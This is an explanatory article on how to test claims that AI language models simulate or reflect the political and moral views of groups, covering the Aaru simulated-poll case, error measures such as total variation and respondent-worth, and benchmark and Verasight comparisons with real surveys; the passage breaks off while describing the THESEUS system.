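# Testing claims that AI systems model the political or moral views of particular groups

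## What the claims say and what would test them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer most of the political and moral questions that pollsters ask people. Researchers, companies, governments and campaigners make many claims about whose views those answers match. Some firms sell simulated survey respondents as a fast, cheap substitute for interviews. Critics say that a chatbot's answers express the opinions of one political camp, and developers reply that their products treat all camps alike. Such claims can in principle be tested, usually by comparing a model's output with what members of the group in question told a survey, how they voted or how they judged a moral case, but the people who make the claims often publish too little for anyone to do this.

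### The Axios story

On March 19, 2026, the American news site Axios published *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with a philanthropist who was launching a maternal health campaign at the think tank Heartland Forward. The article cited new findings by a firm named Aaru that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". Aaru's respondents were AI agents, not people. The firm builds thousands of these agents, gives each an age, an income, a zip code and other traits, and asks them the questions, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*. Axios later added an editor's note and now calls Aaru "an AI simulation research firm" in the text, but it kept the phrase "a majority of people".

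The sponsor had used the same vocabulary. In its press release, Heartland Forward (2026) called the work a "poll" of Americans and mentioned a "simulation-based polling methodology" only in a note near the end. The summary sheet, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), puts trust in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%. In place of a description of the method, it has two paragraphs praising Aaru's data as "exceptionally accurate" and free of the biases of ordinary polling. It gives no question wording, model name or estimate of error. On the same day, Axios' *Thursday's health stories* (2026) carried a poll by the research company Ipsos with the usual details, including a probability sample of 1,225 adults, interview dates of March 6 to 9 and a margin of sampling error of 2.9 points.

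The sentence about doctors and nurses was probably true. In August 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 87% of 1,904 American adults were confident that their own doctor, nurse or other main provider gives trustworthy public health information. CHCF (2026), a health care foundation, found that 90% of Californians trust nurses and 84% trust their personal doctor. These results support "a majority", and Aaru's 52% looks far too low beside them. But the figures may not be comparable, because Heartland Forward was describing physicians and nurses as "messengers" on maternal health. Without Aaru's question, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from wording and how much from error.

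### Models, personas and samples

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue a passage in the manner of almost anyone who has written a lot, which is why people hope to find the opinions of whole groups inside it. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, using example conversations and ratings of its answers. This second stage teaches it to be helpful, to refuse some requests and often to avoid taking sides. An answer about abortion therefore depends on the text, the later training and the exact request, and an outsider can rarely separate the three. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, the pollsters' professional body), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) add that the text may not represent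 the population. They also think that training models to avoid controversy leaves them especially limited on emotionally charged topics.

A persona prompt describes a person or group and tells the model to answer as them. Eli McKown-Dawson gives a typical example in Silver Bulletin, election forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter: a white, college-educated woman who lives in Utah and makes $70,000 a year. Running a few thousand of these prompts with different descriptions produces a table that looks like survey data, a practice researchers call silicon sampling. Commercial versions are more elaborate. Aaru feeds its agents the news that such a person would be likely to read, and its competitor Electric Twin adds clients' own data about the audience being simulated.

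In a random sample, by contrast, people can't volunteer, and chance alone decides who is invited. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* describes how the center, which runs a large panel of human respondents, picks homes at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them. The margin of error measures how much a result could vary because of that chance selection. The Ipsos poll's margin is 2.9 points, which means that if Ipsos drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a figure within 2.9 points of the one from asking every adult. The margin grows as the sample shrinks, so it would be nearly 6 points for a group of 300 people within that poll. It leaves out other sources of error, such as people who decline to answer and misleading questions.

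None of this applies to simulated respondents. A firm can generate 50,000 of them as easily as 500, but the extra ones are more draws from the same model and add no information about the public, as FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains. FiftyPlusOne, which averages polls, published that post a week after the Axios story to announce that it would exclude simulated polls.

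### Three claims, and what a group's view is

People who say that an AI system "has" or "knows" a group's views may be making any of three claims. The simulation claim is that a model told to answer as members of a group gives the answers that group would give. The reflection claim is that a model's own answers, with no role assigned, are closest to one group's views. The even-handedness claim is that a model treats the views of opposing groups alike, whatever its own answers are.

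Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Suppose 70% of conservatives and 20% of liberals oppose a proposal, and a tester asks a model about it many times. The table shows three invented models, with exactly one claim true of each. The reflection claim here is that the model holds conservative views.

| Claim that holds | Opposed, answering as conservatives / as liberals | Opposed, with no role assigned | When users request an essay for each side |
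|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 70% / 20% | 45% | Writes the liberal essay, refuses the conservative one |
| Reflection only | 98% / 2% | 70% | Writes the conservative essay, refuses the liberal one |
| Even-handedness only | 98% / 2% | 45% | Writes both with equal care |

A company can show that its simulated conservatives are accurate without showing which way its chatbot leans politically. A chatbot can also lean strongly to one side and still serve users of all political views equally well.

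The table also treats a group's view as a spread of answers, which is what surveys find. When 70% of conservatives oppose the proposal, "conservatives oppose the proposal" is a fair summary, but it leaves out the other 30%. A model whose simulated conservatives oppose it 98% of the time gets the majority view right but overstates opposition by 28 points. Individuals can also hold positions from opposing sides. In an interview with McKown-Dawson, Natalie Jackson of the polling firm GQR Insights pointed to people in Arizona and Nevada who in 2024 voted for Donald Trump and also for ballot measures expanding abortion rights. A persona built from the phrase "Trump voter" could easily fail to reflect these voters' views on abortion.

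It is unsettled whether simulation understates or exaggerates the differences between groups. McKown-Dawson reads the academic work as showing too small a gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans, but the Pew study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

### Telling a result from an assertion

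An evaluated result names enough about the test for others to repeat it. An advocacy assertion is a claim that someone makes to persuade or sell, without enough stated method for anyone to check. It may still be true, as the Axios sentence probably was. A reader can sort one from the other with a few questions:

- Which model, and which version? Developers update models without notice, so a result from spring may not hold in autumn.
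- Which group, and who counts as a member? Self-described conservatives, registered Republicans and Trump voters overlap, but they are different sets of people.
- Which questions, in what words?
- Which elicitation format? A model that declines to take sides in conversation may pick an option when the prompt offers only multiple choice or forces a vote.
- Which reference data, meaning the human answers, votes or judgments that serve as the yardstick? If they were public before training ended, the model may simply recall them.
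- Which measure of closeness, and against what baseline? An average error of five points means little until one knows how well last year's survey would have done as a guess.
- How much uncertainty? The human sample has some, and the model's answers can shift when a tester repeats or rewords the prompt.
- Who ran the test, and who paid?

Survey researchers already ask each other for much of this. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, requires researchers to disclose the sponsor, wording, population, dates and number of human responses, along with what any AI did and whether humans validated it. It also bars them from calling AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". The code binds only those who subscribe to it, and it has a gap on simulation. Rothschild and colleagues encourage researchers to disclose details of the specific model but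 don't require it, partly because those who buy a vendor's tool often cannot find out these details.

Heartland Forward's material clearly identifies the group, American adults in fifteen audience segments, and who ran and paid for the work. It does not report the model, the format, the reference data, the measure or the uncertainty. In July the same campaign paid for a poll of humans, and Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported its dates, its sample of 1,001 registered voters and its margin of error of 3 points. In that poll, 77% said that maternal health in America needs to improve. Aaru's agents had earlier produced a figure of 88% for the share who see maternal mortality as a serious problem. The poll does not test the simulation because the questions and populations differ.

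Roytburg reports that Aaru invites prospective clients to test its model by handing over an old survey, which the company reruns without seeing the results. He quotes its co-founder Ned Koh summing up the sales pitch as "Do not trust us. Do not trust our model." This could be a real test for the client, but other people have only Aaru's word for its accuracy until somebody publishes the comparison. Koh did not disclose how the system works.

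The example he gave in public shows how much the result depends on the reference data. Ernst & Young, a partner of Aaru, had surveyed 3,600 people in 30 countries, and 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh put the share who actually do so at 20% to 30%. The figure from Aaru's simulated respondents was roughly 40%. That is closer than the survey to Koh's figure for actual behavior, but it is about 42 points below the survey answers, which are what a simulated poll is normally meant to predict. McKown-Dawson also notes that the report by Aaru and Ernst & Young reads like an advertisement and involved no advance prediction.

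Now take the sentence "AI understands conservative voters". It names no model, questions or yardstick, and "understands" could refer to any of the three claims. Versions that somebody could test might run as follows, with invented thresholds:

- Simulation: told to answer as self-described conservative registered voters, a named version of a model gives percentages on 40 listed policy questions that fall, on average, within four points of a probability survey run after its training ended, and it beats a guess based on the previous year's survey.
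- Reflection: with no role assigned, in multiple choice and in free text, the same model's answers to those questions lie closer to conservatives' answers than to those of liberals, moderates or voters as a whole, by more than sampling chance and repeated runs can explain.
- Even-handedness: when users ask for the best case on each side of those questions, the model complies equally often for both, and readers from both camps rate the conservative and liberal essays as equally good.

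The dates matter in the simulation version because stored results from old surveys would be enough to pass a test on old questions. The even-handedness version needs the quality ratings because a model that gave every side the same useless answer would still treat all sides alike.

### Measurement or prediction

The dispute over whether to call silicon sampling a "poll" comes from a disagreement about what a simulated answer is. For McKown-Dawson, polling is "fundamentally a data collection process". Silicon sampling uses training text and demographic descriptions to predict a poll's results without collecting anything from the public, so it resembles an election forecast. Silver, in a comment on the same article, argues that original data becomes relatively more valuable as AI makes statistical inference cheaper. A model might estimate reasonably well what young Black men who voted for Trump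 think. If those men changed their minds, it would miss the shift, and a campaign that had interviewed them would know something its competitors did not.

Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center dispute the premise that simulations have no new information to draw on. An AI agent can look up the news before it answers, and a designer can give it the same outlets that people in its demographic follow. This partly answers the objection, because the agent learns what has happened since its training. But it must still infer how the group reacted, which is what a pollster wants to know.

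Ben Warner, who co-founded Electric Twin and so has a product to sell, accepts the distinction between polls and models but denies that it counts against his business. He told McKown-Dawson that polling and simulation are different tools, and that one should not "use a saw to try [to] do the job of a hammer". He also argues that researchers' failure to get a simple version to work does not show that a more elaborate one fails. His firm averages many predictions from different models and prompts for each simulated person, and he showed McKown-Dawson a comparison in which it replicated survey results more accurately than a method from a recent paper. His logic is sound, but it puts the burden of proof on the firms, since only they can test their private systems. Warner also conceded that other data would probably not predict votes better than asking people whom they will vote for.

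The computer scientist Ben Recht doubts that polls are clean measurements. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) writes that a measurement needs something that exists and can be quantified. A count of ballots qualifies, but the share of likely voters who "would vote for" a candidate today is much less clearly defined. He grants that language models are excellent at prediction and says the academic disagreement is about measurement and interpretation, including how simulated people can match a group's average while showing no diversity within it. In an earlier post, which Theory of Computing Report republished as *Unreal Is Here* (2026), he argued that pollsters' own practices had led toward simulated polling. So few people respond that pollsters rely on statistical models to correct their numbers, and once the purpose of a poll is to forecast an election, dropping the interviews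 looks like the logical next step.

The pollster G. Elliott Morris reports in Strength In Numbers' *All polls are models now* (2026) that response rates to Pew's telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% by 2018. When Morris took one firm's interviews from a Wisconsin primary and weighted them to a better estimate of who votes in August, the error on the margin fell from about 24 points to about 10. Much of what readers see in a modern poll therefore comes from the pollster's model of the electorate.

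McKown-Dawson had anticipated this point. He argued that adjusting what people said differs from predicting what they would say, because real answers can contradict the model, and this seems right. Rothschild and colleagues likewise call an AI response an approximation of what a person might say, not an observation. On this view, a simulated poll is a prediction, and testing it requires interviews with people, which have errors of their own. For example, Morris's own surveys from May to July 2026 showed the Democrats ahead by either 7.1 or 9.2 points, depending on which defensible count of party supporters he used to weight the results.

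## How closeness to a group's views is measured

A test of a simulated poll usually produces two sets of percentages for each question, one from a model and one from people. The tester must then turn the differences into a score, using one of several standard formulas that can rank the same models differently. The tester also needs a baseline to compare the score with, such as the error a real survey would show by chance or the accuracy of a simple guess.

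### Four measures of error

Mean absolute error is the average gap between the model's percentages and the human ones. Write $h_k$ for the share of people who chose option $k$, $m_k$ for the model's figure and $K$ for the number of options. For one question,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m_k - h_k|$$

and testers average this over all questions. The result is in percentage points and easy to read, but it shrinks as the number of options grows. If a model puts 10% of people in the wrong option, the error is 10 points on a yes/no question and only 4 points on a question with five options, since three of the five gaps are zero. The formula also ignores direction. A model that is 5 points too liberal on every question scores the same as one whose 5-point errors fall on both sides, though only the first has a political slant.

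Total variation distance removes the dependence on the number of options:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m_k - h_k|$$

Total variation distance is the smallest share of people who would have to change their answers for two sets of percentages to match. It ignores how far apart the answers are on the scale. Suppose a group splits 40/30/20/10 across "strongly support", "support", "oppose" and "strongly oppose". One model predicts 30/40/20/10 and another predicts 30/30/20/20. Both predictions are at a distance of 0.10 from the group's answers, although the first misplaces a tenth of the group by one step and the second misplaces a tenth by the full length of the scale.

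Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, counts the steps. If $H_k$ and $M_k$ are the shares choosing option $k$ or any option before it,

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|M_k - H_k|$$

The first model now scores 0.10 and the second 0.30. The measure works only when the answers have an order, so it can't be used for a question about which party someone supports. It also assumes that all steps between neighboring answers are equal, though going from "support" to "oppose" is arguably a bigger change than going from "strongly support" to "support".

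Individual agreement requires a survey that links each person's answers to a description of that person. The model answers as each person, and its score is the share of people whose answers it matches. A model can score high and still misestimate the group's overall split. If 80% of a group supports a policy, a model that answers "support" for everyone matches 80% of them but estimates the group's support at 100%. A model that picks "support" at random 80% of the time reproduces the group's split but matches only 68% of individuals (0.8² + 0.2²).

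*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On American social attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model tied with it. On questions about values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and no model got above 28%. But when asked for percentages instead of single answers, most of the models came close to the overall spread of American opinion. Agreement on separate questions also can't show whether a simulated person holds a realistic combination of views. That requires measures that treat a person's answers as a whole set.

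The choice of measure can change which model ranks first, so a tester who chooses it after seeing the results can often choose the winner too. *Posterior Twins* (2026), whose authors tested their own models alongside others, reports two measures on 226 examples: modal accuracy, which scores only the top answer, and Wasserstein distance, which is smaller when a model's spread of answers is closer to the human spread. GPT-5.4 was less accurate than Claude Opus 4.7 (74.9% against 77.0%) but had a smaller distance (2.59 against 2.87). One of the authors' own models had a much smaller distance, 1.16, with an accuracy of 70.5%.

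### The sampling floor

Even a perfect model would seldom score zero, because the human figures usually come from a sample. If half of a large group holds a view, the chance error, called the sampling floor, averages about 1.3 points for random samples of 1,000 members, 2.3 points for samples of 300 and 4 points for samples of 100. A model that appears to be 2 points away from a subgroup, based on a sample of 300 people, may be exactly right.

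In one of the formats tested in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), models wrote out 30 simulated answers per question. They calculated that even 30 answers drawn at random from the true distribution would have a total variation distance of 0.115 from it, so a score near 0.115 was the best that could be expected in that format.

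The floor also limits what a tester can prove. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) puts the smallest margin that an independent simulation can pass at 1.645 times the standard error of the human result. In the experiment it examines, with 70 discussion groups in each condition, an AI facilitator led groups to cover 2.9 more facts. The smallest margin was 1.33 facts, almost half of that effect. By the same rule, the smallest margin for a subgroup of 300 people on an evenly split question is about 4.7 points, so a tester could not use that subgroup to show that a model is within 3 points of the truth.

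Tests of how closely a model matches a group's views are often inconclusive. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six models answer 60 survey questions for 12 countries and checked whether the simulated differences between countries were within ten points of the real ones. Of 14,388 comparisons, 20% fell within that margin and 32% fell outside it. The real and simulated samples were too small to settle the other 48%.

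### Worth in respondents

A pollster can't tell from an error of 0.02 on one of these scales how many interviews a model could save, so *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) converts error into a number of respondents. A model is worth $r$ respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as the results from $r$ randomly chosen members of the population.

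The conversion starts from the variance of one person's answer,

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k(1-h_k)$$

which is 0.50 for an even split between two options, 0.32 for an 80/20 split and zero when everyone agrees. A random sample of $n$ people has an expected squared error of $V/n$, adding up the squared errors on all the options. Let $G$ be the model's squared error, calculated in the same way. With both quantities averaged over many questions, the model matches $r$ people when $G = V/r$, so

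$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

Here is an invented test with three questions:

| True shares | Model's prediction | Absolute error | Variance of one answer | Model's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 66/34 | 6 points | 0.48 | 0.0072 |
| 50/50 | 52/48 | 2 points | 0.50 | 0.0008 |
| 80/20 | 90/10 | 10 points | 0.32 | 0.0200 |
| Average | | 6 points | 0.433 | 0.0093 |

The worth is 0.433 divided by 0.0093, or about 46 respondents. If the model had missed by exactly 6 points every time, its mean absolute error would be the same but its worth would be 60 respondents, because squaring gives large misses more weight. Here the 10-point miss accounts for 71% of the total squared error.

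This unit is practical because it can be added to a poll's sample size. A pollster who has interviewed $n$ people can treat the model's prediction as $r$ extra respondents in a weighted average, and the result is equivalent to a poll of $n + r$ people. A model worth 23 respondents turns a poll of 50 people into the equivalent of 73, a real saving in interviews, but it turns a poll of 1,000 into the equivalent of only 1,023. The pollster doesn't need to know $r$ exactly. Bang and colleagues prove that any weight up to twice the correct one is better than ignoring the model, and that three times the correct weight raises the squared error by at most 12.5% over using the interviews alone.

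Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) developed an earlier version of this measure in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* They looked for the number of simulated answers a researcher can use before the confidence interval becomes too narrow and misses the human result too often. Bang and colleagues found that one of that paper's formulas gave roughly half as many respondents per model as their own, though the models came out in nearly the same order. A figure such as "worth 20 respondents" is therefore incomplete without the definition used to calculate it.

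### Errors that cancel

Every measure so far can show a close match for a whole population and a poor one for the groups inside it. Suppose 90% of one group and 15% of another, equal in size, disapprove of a president, and a model estimates 76% and 29%. The topline, the figure for everyone, is 52.5% in both the real and the simulated data. But the model is 14 points off for each group, and it shrinks the gap between them from 75 points to 47. By the formula above, it is worth between five and six respondents from each group.

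Errors that exaggerate the difference between groups can also cancel out in the topline. With 98% and 7%, the topline is again 52.5%. The Pew study found this kind of distortion between demographic groups. An accurate topline is therefore very weak evidence for a claim about conservatives or any other part of the population.

Errors in the same direction have the opposite effect. If a model's figures are 10 points too high for both groups, the gap between them is right but the levels are wrong. Much of the error Zerhoudi measured was like this. The six models shared 58% of their error variance, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country, so subtracting one country's figure from another's removed it. The average error was 19.9 points for levels and 16.6 points for differences. When Zerhoudi estimated the constant part from seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions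 for the other five, the average error on levels fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. A tester can't tell from the accuracy of the topline, the group levels or the gap alone how accurate the other two are, and so has to report all three.

### What current models are worth

Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models from six developers. Eleven were commercial GPT and Claude models, and five were open models small enough to run on one or two consumer graphics cards. The researchers gave most models the question and a description of the population, and asked them to estimate, without searching the web, what percentage chose each option. The three smallest couldn't do this reliably, so the researchers used the probabilities these models assigned to each answer and corrected them with data from other surveys.

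The 961 older questions came from seven survey programs. Their results were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The researchers therefore added a post-cutoff test of 250 questions that nine pollsters in nine countries asked between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after the models' training had ended. They also scored three guesses that need no model.

| Source of the prediction | Worth on 961 older questions | Worth on 250 new questions |
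|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 4 | 5 |
| Average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8 | 13 |
| Another population's real answer to the same question | 10 | 17 |
| Five open models | 6 to 8 | 7 to 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 23 | 49 |

Across all sixteen models, the equivalent poll size ranged from 6 to 23 respondents on the older questions and from 7 to 49 on the new ones. On the older questions, none of the open models did as well as a baseline that used another population's answer. That baseline existed for only 24 questions in the new polls, so its figure there is rough. The best commercial models clearly outperform the simple guesses, but a poll of 49 respondents is still very small.

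Models did better on polls they could not have seen, largely because those polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe. On the older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 79 respondents on a set of American questions and 45 on the European Social Survey, but only 17 on surveys from Africa and 17 on surveys from Latin America. Memory probably helped on the General Social Survey, a much-cited American study, where the same model was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions, far above its result on any other program.

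These averages also don't show how much the models' accuracy varies from question to question. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than its average worth on about three-quarters of the older questions, and the worst tenth accounted for half of its total squared error. Without interviews, a user can't be sure which questions are in that tenth.

Simulating individuals brought no consistent benefit over asking for percentages. When the researchers had each model answer as sixteen separate personas, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 22 respondents instead of 23, and GPT-6.1 Sol was worth 16 instead of 20. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that percentages a model states directly tend to be more accurate than those built up from simulated people, except in models trained specifically on human behavior. Commercial silicon sampling uses far more personas with richer descriptions, so these results don't settle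 how well it works, but vendors should show that their thousands of agents give more accurate results than a single request for percentages.

### Why agreement between models is poor evidence

When several models from competing companies give the same figure for a group, their agreement does not confirm it, because models tend to make similar errors. If the errors of the sixteen models were unrelated, the models together would be worth 207 respondents, the sum of what each is worth alone. Bang and colleagues found that the best combination was worth only 25, against 23 for the best single model. The two strongest models were almost three times closer to each other than to the truth, in squared distance. When the best model missed a share by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

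Disagreement between models is more useful. Zerhoudi found that when models disagreed, their average was more likely to be wrong, especially on differences between countries. But removing the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement only lowered the failure rate among comparisons the data could settle from 63.7% to 54.8%. Disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all the models share.

These results suggest that Electric Twin gains little by averaging across models and prompts. The firm also uses its clients' own data, which is much more promising.

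### What real answers add

Bang and colleagues tested subgroup predictions on 246 questions from weekly polls by The Economist and YouGov, with results for twenty groups defined by demographics, party, ideology and 2024 vote. When Claude Fable 5.2 was asked about each group with no other information, its estimates were as accurate as a sample of 27 members of that group. Using the poll's overall result as the guess for every group was as accurate as a sample of 15. When the researchers included the overall result in the prompt, the model's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 163.

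Most of the gain comes from a simple correction based on real poll results for all adults. Suppose a model estimates that 62% of Republicans and 50% of all adults hold a view, but a real poll finds 44% among all adults. The model was 6 points too high overall, so it is probably too high for Republicans as well. Adding its estimated 12-point gap between Republicans and all adults to the real 44% gives a corrected estimate of 56% for Republicans. This correction alone raised Claude Fable 5.2 from 27 to 116.

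The correction works because the errors overlap, and the same overlap makes a second model nearly useless. For two errors of equal size with correlation $\rho$, averaging two models multiplies the worth of one by $2/(1+\rho)$, while correcting one model with a known answer multiplies it by $1/(2(1-\rho))$. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging in a second model increases the worth by 11%, while correcting with a known answer multiplies it by 2.5.

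The figure of 163 is for a model combined with a fresh poll of the whole population. The model alone was worth 27 respondents. Even with the poll's overall result, it was worth 103 Black and 118 Hispanic respondents, fewer than the roughly 170 and 200 the poll had interviewed. For men and women, whose views differ little from the population's, the overall result alone was worth 179 respondents, far more than the 34 for the best model on its own. The main subgroup test also relied on one pollster around one American election, although the gain reappeared in two later reports that the researchers had set aside and in party results from other pollsters.

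A recent survey is an even harder baseline to beat. On 44 questions that the weekly poll repeated, the previous result was as accurate as a sample of 286 respondents, while the best unaided model was as accurate as a sample of 86. If a firm reports a small error on a question that polls ask regularly, it may have shown little more than that opinion had barely changed.

Bang and colleagues note that the limits they found might not apply to models with web search or special training on surveys. They also compare models with simple random samples, but real polls with complicated designs are often only as precise as a simple random sample with fewer respondents.

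### Earlier benchmarks

Meister and colleagues tested five models on American political questions, international surveys and interest in books, asking each to represent groups such as Democrats or women. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came closest, with a total variation distance of 0.226, compared with 0.363 for a baseline that gives every answer an equal share. On the two datasets where the researchers also asked people to guess other groups' answers, GPT-4 was closer than the people were, at 0.204 compared with 0.250. The way the researchers elicited answers mattered more than which model they tested. GPT-4's distance was 0.229 when it stated percentages, but 0.550, much worse than the baseline, when the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to each answer letter.

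A year later Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built the comparison with equal shares into the score itself:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(h,m)}{\text{TVD}(h,u)}\right)$$

where $u$ gives every option the same share. A perfect prediction scores 100 and equal shares score 0. Because the formula breaks down when people really do split evenly, the researchers divide by the average for the whole dataset. Across 20 datasets and 45 models, the best score was 40.80, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ten models scored below zero. On questions chosen because groups differ, the scores of five leading models fell by 1 to 5 points when they had to represent a specific group instead of the general population. The loss was about 5 points for groups defined by politics and 10 for groups defined by religious practice.

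Hu and colleagues also compared thirteen models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training improved predictions by up to 40 points where most people agreed and made them worse where opinion was most divided. A high average score on a mix of questions may therefore be weak evidence of a model's accuracy on contested political ones.

The models in both benchmarks are now old, so their scores shouldn't be quoted as the state of the art. For opinion surveys, the figures from Bang and colleagues have replaced them, because that study tested much newer models and took most of its older questions from SimBench. The two scales can't be converted exactly, since one uses absolute gaps and the other squared gaps. They do share one reference point, because predicting equal shares for every answer scores 0 on SimBench and about 4 respondents on the other scale. SimBench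 is still broader, as it includes moral dilemmas and economic choices.

Newer models will probably raise these figures again. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) found that opinion simulation improved steadily as developers used more computing power, but more slowly for populations with little presence in English web text. If that continues, models may improve fastest for the groups that pollsters already reach most easily.

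## Simulated group answers compared with real surveys

Most of the estimates Bang and colleagues scored came from asking a model directly for percentages. Commercial silicon sampling usually adds up the answers of simulated individuals instead. Researchers who compared these totals with real surveys found the best matches on questions where party loyalty largely determines the answer. They disagree about whether the method exaggerates or understates the differences between groups.

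### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many*. They created a simulated counterpart for each real respondent to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. They turned the respondent's race, gender, age, ideology, party and other traits into a short first-person backstory and gave it to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. To get a vote, they ended the backstory with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for and recorded the probability that the model gave to each candidate's name.

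Argyle and colleagues were looking for a property they named algorithmic fidelity, meaning that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model should mirror those in many different human groups. They answered the criticism that language models are biased by arguing that a model has absorbed many biases, each tied to a kind of person, so describing a kind of person to the model should bring out the matching bias.

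GPT-3's simulated vote matched the real respondent's vote in 85% to 89% of cases for the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The match was closest in 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended, so the model was not just repeating published results. In a separate test, GPT-3 listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and human judges thought its lists were written by people about as often as they thought so of lists that people had written.

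But the backstories included party and ideology, and a strong Republican's vote is easy to guess without a language model. For respondents who leaned toward neither party, the match was only a little better than a coin toss.

In a harder test, Bisbee and four co-authors (2024) had ChatGPT rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* again took its personas from real ANES respondents. The average ratings came close to the real averages, but simulated people differed from one another less than real people do, an error called compression. As a result, a margin of error calculated from simulated answers will be too small. If the answers spread half as widely as real ones, the margin will be half as wide as it should be.

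Relationships between traits and opinions also differed. A regression coefficient estimates how an opinion varies with one trait, such as age, among people who are otherwise alike. In Bisbee's comparison, 48% of the coefficients from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from those in the real survey. In about a third of these, the sign flipped, so a trait associated with warmer feelings among real people was associated with colder ones in the simulation. The results were worse when the personas left out party and ideology.

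Small changes to the prompt also altered the answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months, presumably because OpenAI had updated ChatGPT.

### Verasight's first three tests

GPT-3 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT are long out of date. G. Elliott Morris leads a more recent series of tests by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of its own panel of human respondents and would lose business if simulation worked well.

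In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) built personas from 1,500 American adults whom Verasight had polled in June 2025. Each persona contained one respondent's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party, and Morris prompted the model to return the answer that this person would most likely give. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 points across several OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, was the most accurate, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5. The 4-point figure overstates the accuracy a user could expect without a human poll, because Morris identified the best model only after seeing the real answers.

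The best model did well on President Trump's approval rating but badly on a question about whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Morris chose zoning because the debate behind the question was more recent than the model's training data.

| Answer | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump | 42% | 39% |
| Disapprove of Trump | 55% | 60% |
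| Don't know | 3% | 0% |
| Limit zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep zoning rules | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation reversed the public's preference on zoning, and nearly all of the error came from undecided people. Almost a third of real people had no opinion, but the model produced no one without an opinion, and its figures look as if all the undecided people had chosen to limit the rules. A company that used this result would have concluded that a majority backed the change, when only 28% did.

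The errors for groups were also larger than the approval figures showed, averaging 8 points. Among simulated Black respondents, 85% disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% in the real poll. Among simulated young people, 76% disapproved, compared with 68%. For respondents whom the poll classed as "other race", simulated disapproval was 20 points too low. The model also gave the wrong answer for about a fifth of the individuals who approved of Trump and about a fifth of those who disapproved.

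Giving the model more information often failed to help. When Morris added 50 real personas and their answers as examples, the error on the population figures rose from 4 to 6 points. Verasight switched to GPT-5 for a second round of tests, reported in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*. It had the model reason step by step and added each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. Estimates of the vote for Congress improved, but those of Trump's approval got worse, and the error on immigration reached 11.3 points.

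Both rounds covered a few political questions that the testers had picked themselves. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, by Morris and Leff, used questions submitted by outside pollsters and market researchers, which are a fairer sample of what clients want to know. Verasight put the questions to 2,000 adults and to 2,000 simulated counterparts run on GPT-5.2. The simulated results were off by an average of 14.5 points across the 305 answer options to 52 questions about health care, education, technology, society, daily life and politics.

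That figure makes the errors look small because it averages them over about six options per question. Adding up the errors shows that on a typical question, about 43 of every 100 simulated respondents would have had to change their answer to match the real split. The researchers left out questions that let people pick several answers because the results on those were even worse.

### THESEUS

In June 2026 the company published a fourth experiment, an attempt to give simulation its best chance. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, built a system they called THESEUS, which works in five steps:

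1. The team drew 1,000 adult citizens from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with their age, sex, race, education, income and location. These records became the "agents".
2. It added facts about each agent's local area, such as median income and the 2020 presidential vote.
3. The census doesn't ask about politics. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews therefore assigned each agent a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a main source of news.
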